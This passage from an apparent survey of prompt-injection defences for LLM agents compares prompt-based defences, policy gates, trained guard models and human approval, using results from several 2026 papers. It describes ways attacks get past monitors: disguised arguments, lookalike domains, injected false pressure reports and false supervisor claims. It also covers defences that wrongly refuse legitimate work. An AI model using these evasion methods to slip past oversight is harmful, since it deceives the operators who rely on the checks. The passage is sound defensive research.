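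Noor and Jiang adapted the pairing for SED by giving the synthesizer a matching legitimate request along with the harmful episode. A person has to choose that request, and it may not cover every legitimate variant.

### Testing a rule before storing it

Their second repair checks each new rule automatically:

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the harmful action, such as adding one person, adding several or inviting someone from outside.
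2. Ordinary code checks whether the rule blocks adding, inviting or granting access regardless of who asked. A model also judges whether the rule would reject any of the eight requests.
3. If either check finds the rule too broad, the synthesizer rewrites it to exempt the user's own requests. The software allows two rewrites.
4. The software stores a rule that passes and still detects the original attack. If no version passes, it stores the narrowest one that detects the attack.

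The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed after poisoning. These runs are separate from the ones that produced the 18 of 50 result, so they have their own baseline. The figures for gpt-oss-120b cover only the two tasks it could reliably complete with a clean library.

| Repair | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% |
| Matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| Test of the rule's breadth | 88% | 60% |

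The original injection still failed in all 60 trials in every condition. Both repairs clearly help, but the results do not show which is better, because their ranking differs between the models. The breadth test did better on the task of adding several people, which Nemotron completed in eight of ten runs with the breadth test and three of ten with the single example.

Noor and Jiang knew which attack they were trying to stop, and their code looks specifically for rules about adding people and granting access. A rule about payments or deleting files might need a different check. The test can also miss a legitimate use if the model doesn't include it in the eight requests it writes.

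Other learning defences check for different faults. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, which writes small programs that detect risks and audits each one before reuse. The audit looks for security flaws in the code, so a program that blocks too much could still pass. With two of the models tested, more than 20% of new programs on average had security flaws.

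Even when SED's rule correctly exempted the user's own requests, the agent sometimes read the rule and still refused a request that resembled the attack. A policy gate that recorded whether the user had asked for the action, as FORGE does, could apply the exemption in code, but Noor and Jiang did not test one.

### Waiting for more evidence

A defence could also wait before relying on a new rule. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, built a guard that learns from users' reports of its mistakes. It uses a broad rule only when a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy is high enough:

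confidence = the lower δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

Here, s is the number of cases that support the rule and c is the number that contradict it. If δ is 10% and there are no contradictions, one supporting case gives a confidence of about 0.32 and ten give about 0.81, although simple accuracy would be 100% for both.

When Kim and colleagues made 20% of the reports wrong, LiSA's F1 score (a measure of correct decisions, with a maximum of 1) was 0.917 with the confidence check and 0.854 without it. A similar check in SED would limit the influence of a single poisoned episode. But the wrong reports were random, whereas an attacker could repeat the same injection until the rule had enough support. Waiting for that support would also delay a good rule after a real attack, leaving the agent exposed to the same injection.

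## The same attacks against constraints in the prompt and outside it

Researchers usually test a defence on their own choice of tasks and models, so comparing separate papers rarely shows whether an agent is safer with a constraint in its prompt or in a policy gate. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested both kinds of defence against the same attacks, with a single definition of harm.

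### Thirteen tasks and four monitors

Their agent has 12 tools. Five read or list web pages, files, emails and database records, and the attacker's text arrives through these tools. The other seven can do damage by sending email, posting data to a website, writing files, deleting files, changing a configuration, running shell commands, or adjusting a setpoint, which is the value an industrial controller tries to maintain. Each of the 13 tasks needs one to three tool calls.

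A separate program checks whether an attack succeeded. It converts each executed call to a standard form and compares it with what the user's request authorises, independently of any defence. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 episodes by hand, and each agreed with the program's labels at least 96% of the time.

The four monitors are policy gates of increasing strictness. The researchers tested each one on 33 attack variants that would do harm if executed:

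| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the tool is on an approved list | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | The call's arguments as well | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | The same, with protection against disguised arguments | 6 |
| Task permissions | Whether the current task needs this exact call, and whether it would send out confidential data | 1 |

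Many of the variants disguise a forbidden argument. One adds the attacker to a list of legitimate recipients, another uses a domain that resembles an approved one, and another writes a number as text to get past a setpoint limit. Two companies that both have a gate for outgoing email could therefore get very different protection.

### Results with real models

The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones for each combination of defence and model. They counted a warning in the prompt, spotlighting, and a detector as prompt defences, although the detector is a separate check in which the same model classifies the text.

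The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's call, how often the attack succeeded, and how often the agent completed ordinary tasks. Each cell gives the smaller model's result first.

| Defence | Attack proposed | Attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 86% | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning | 65% / 55% | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% / 42% | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
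| Spotlighting and detector | 12% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| Tool list | 63% / 88% | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% / 81% | 10% / 21% | 73% / 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% / 81% | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Task permissions | 64% / 84% | 1.3% / 7.7% | 71% / 99% |
| Task permissions, spotlighting and detector | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

With task permissions, both models still tried to carry out most of the attacks, and the monitor stopped nearly all of these attempts. The monitor also helped the smaller model with ordinary work, because without a defence that model made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary episodes.

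On the larger model, though, spotlighting with the detector did better than the strictest monitor, stopping every attack without reducing the number of completed tasks. But these attacks were static, and Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break several detectors that had looked just as good. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that a team of attacking agents can still find injections that work on the most robust models.

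Simple and hardened argument checks gave almost the same results here, since the real models didn't disguise their arguments. In a simulation where the attacker did try disguises and had up to 25 attempts, the simple checks failed in 85% of cases and the hardened ones in 31%. A company that tested only with ordinary injections would have no reason to choose the hardened checks.

### The false pressure report

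Every attack that got past the strictest monitor came from one task, in which the agent writes a report on the pressure in a piece of equipment. The injection gets it to write that the pressure is normal. The call is within the agent's permissions because the user asked for a report and the agent writes it to the right place. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly over the tasks, all 12 attacks on this task succeeded against the larger model. The 7.7% therefore depends mostly on how many such tasks the researchers included, and an agent that mainly writes reports could do much worse.

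Aljumaily and colleagues also score harm from 0 to 10 according to the tool the agent uses. Writing a file scores 3 whatever the file contains, while changing a setpoint scores 9. By this measure, little harm gets past the monitor, but a false pressure reading in a file could lead an operator to make a dangerous change by hand.

The low rates also depend on an ideal policy. The monitor's permissions are identical to the list the scoring program uses to define unauthorised actions, so the monitor could hardly fail on the actions the list covers. The researchers simulated an incomplete policy by including each rule with a fixed probability. With a model that always obeys the attacker, average harm rose from 0.69 when every rule was present to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being included, and to 3.21 at 60%.

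### Persistent attackers in simulation

In the paper's simulation, every prompt defence failed 100% of the time within 25 attempts, while task permissions failed 8% of the time. The failure of the prompt defences was close to inevitable because the researchers assumed that attacks get stronger and prompt defences get weaker with each attempt.

The results on real models only partly support the assumption. The researchers used the measured success rates to estimate how often each defense would fail if an attacker made ten independent attempts with the best fixed attack. The warning alone would fail 91% of the time on the smaller model and 85% on the larger one. Spotlighting with the detector would fail 38% of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger one.

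A separate test on the smaller model also contradicted the idea that attacks form a scale from weak to strong. The model obeyed 50% of injections that attributed the request to the document's owner, but only 4% of those written as an urgent system notice, even though the researchers had ranked the system notice as the stronger attack. Leong also found that some models obeyed a casual request more often than an official-looking one.

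The simulation's evidence is more convincing for the case where the attacker fully controls the model. Prompt defences are useless in that case by definition, but the strictest monitor still limits the attacker to actions the task permits. Attacks succeeded in 23% of these episodes, and none involved the most dangerous tools.

### Asking a person to approve

A person might catch the false report, so the researchers also simulated human approval. Their reviewer gets worse with a heavy workload and with repeated requests:

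chance of catching a bad request = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of approval requests per ordinary task, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the same episode. If L is 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of bad requests at first and about 36% after ten earlier ones.

Adding approval for only the most dangerous tools made no difference, because the strictest monitor had already blocked every harmful call to them. When any call with side effects required approval once the agent had read untrusted text, attack success against a fully controlled model fell from 23% to 9%. The software has to track whether untrusted text has entered the session, and the simulation assumes it does so correctly 95% of the time. If the tracking always failed, the defense would be no weaker than the monitor alone.

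Approval without a monitor failed completely against an attacker who kept asking. Even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through in 93% of episodes, because the small chance of missing each request adds up. The researchers propose an approval budget, where the software denies every request after a fixed number. A budget of one request per episode reduced the rate of severe actions from 100% to 17%, and a budget of two reduced it to 37%.

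Real people seem to do worse than this simulated reviewer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

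With a conventional approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When they could also see the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%. With an interface that stated the combined effect of those steps, they approved 24%, though the difference between 32.5% and 24% could be due to chance. Decisions took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt. About half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and an employee who sees one unsafe request a month would probably pay less attention.

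Setting rules in advance may not help people block more overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. One group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent asked. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions in this group, 133 of which people had approved when asked. The group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually.

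Some users stop reviewing actions and turn on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions had gone through on automatic approval.

### A trained guard

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares putting a company's policy in the agent's own prompt with having a second model check the agent's actions. The policies contain rules such as a maximum transfer amount, a ban on backdated entries, or a second approval for large payments. Every violation in the tests uses a permitted tool, so a list of allowed tools would not catch any of them.

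They trained the guard, based on the open model Qwen3-14B, in ten rounds:

1. An attacking model writes requests, some meant to cause a violation and some legitimate.
2. An agent that has not seen the policy proposes tool calls.
3. The software runs the calls in a simulated environment. A language model labels each one as compliant or not, and a program checks the rules separately.
4. The guard trains on equal numbers of violations and compliant calls, including some that it had judged wrongly.
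5. Attack strategies that prove useful go into an archive for later rounds.

When in use, the guard receives the policy, the user's request, the proposed call, a description of the tool and some information about the current state, but not the result of the call. The table shows results first for scenarios related to the training ones, then for less closely related ones. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5.

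| Set-up | Attack success rate | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Separate guard before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Separate guard after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained guard reduced attack success by 44% and 40% compared with putting the policy in the prompt, and it refused fewer legitimate requests. Without training, the guard missed more violations than the agent did when given the policy, so moving the policy to a separate model was not enough by itself. The guard is probably a much smaller model than the agent, which makes the result after training more impressive.

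The guard can answer a call with "verify" or "block", but only "block" stops the call. Part of the improvement came from the guard blocking calls that it would have marked "verify" before training. When Shang and colleagues counted both responses as blocks, attacks in the related scenarios succeeded 3.2% of the time before training and 3.0% after, while refusals fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. A company willing to refuse more legitimate work could therefore get most of the security from the untrained model by treating "verify" as a block.

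The guard also had trouble outside its training environment. In a small test where another model simulated the tool responses, it missed only 2% of violations but blocked 48% of compliant calls.

### What the guard reads

A separate guard stores the constraint outside the agent's prompt, so compaction can't erase the guard's copy. An attacker who deceives the agent must also get past the guard. But the guard is also a language model, and it reads text that an attacker can influence. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, the attacker writes the request that the guard reads. With the office assistant, a stranger's email could influence the subject and body of the message that the guard judges.

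Giving the guard less to read would make it safer but also less useful. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, point out that the same booking can be allowed if the customer has confirmed it and forbidden otherwise, so no guard that sees only the tool call can get both cases right. They found that 29 of 43 requirements in an airline's policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. When they removed the conversation from their guard's input, the agent completed none of the tasks that required changing a booking.

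Their guard reads the whole conversation and held up fairly well in three small tests. Without an attack, the agent correctly handled, in each of four trials, all 24 tasks that called for a refusal. When the user falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, it did so for 21 of the 24, compared with 18 for an agent without the guard. A separate reviewer also seems to help. When the agent reviewed its own actions using the same policy and checklist, it consistently completed 50% of all airline tasks, compared with 58% with the guard and 46% with neither kind of review.

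A guard can also rely less on what people claim. *PolicyGuide* (2026) requires evidence from tools before it accepts that a customer qualifies for something. With it, persuasive users got a forbidden change through in 8.7% of trials, compared with 12.5% with the guard that Kang and colleagues built and 20% with neither. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that an agent's justification makes a model more likely to approve its action, and that describing the action's actual effect largely removes this influence. Tool results can still contain an attacker's text, so these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

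### The missing comparison

Nobody has yet tested the same policy in the agent's prompt, in a trained guard and in a gate made of fixed rules, using a strong current model and attackers who adapt to each defence. Shang and colleagues did not compare their guard with a complete set of coded rules. Their benchmark would not allow a fair comparison, because a program that checks those rules helped select the test cases and would almost inevitably score very well on them.

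Yu and colleagues came closest with their tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where they ran the same static attack against every defence on the same model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to zero with their compiled gate, to 11.8% when the agent was limited to tools chosen for each task, to 31.9% when the software repeated the user's request, and to 36.5% with spotlighting. With no attack, however, the agent completed 71% of tasks with the gate and 83% when the software repeated the request. They also tried an adaptive attack, but only on the gate and the undefended agent.

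Narisetty and colleagues argue that the good results for gates come mostly from fixed benchmarks, as those for prompt defences did before adaptive attacks broke them. Fixed rules may well be harder to beat, because the attacker can't simply persuade the gate and has to find a harmful action that the rules permit. A fair test would therefore have to include attacks that stay within the rules, such as the false pressure report, and count the legitimate work that each defence refuses.
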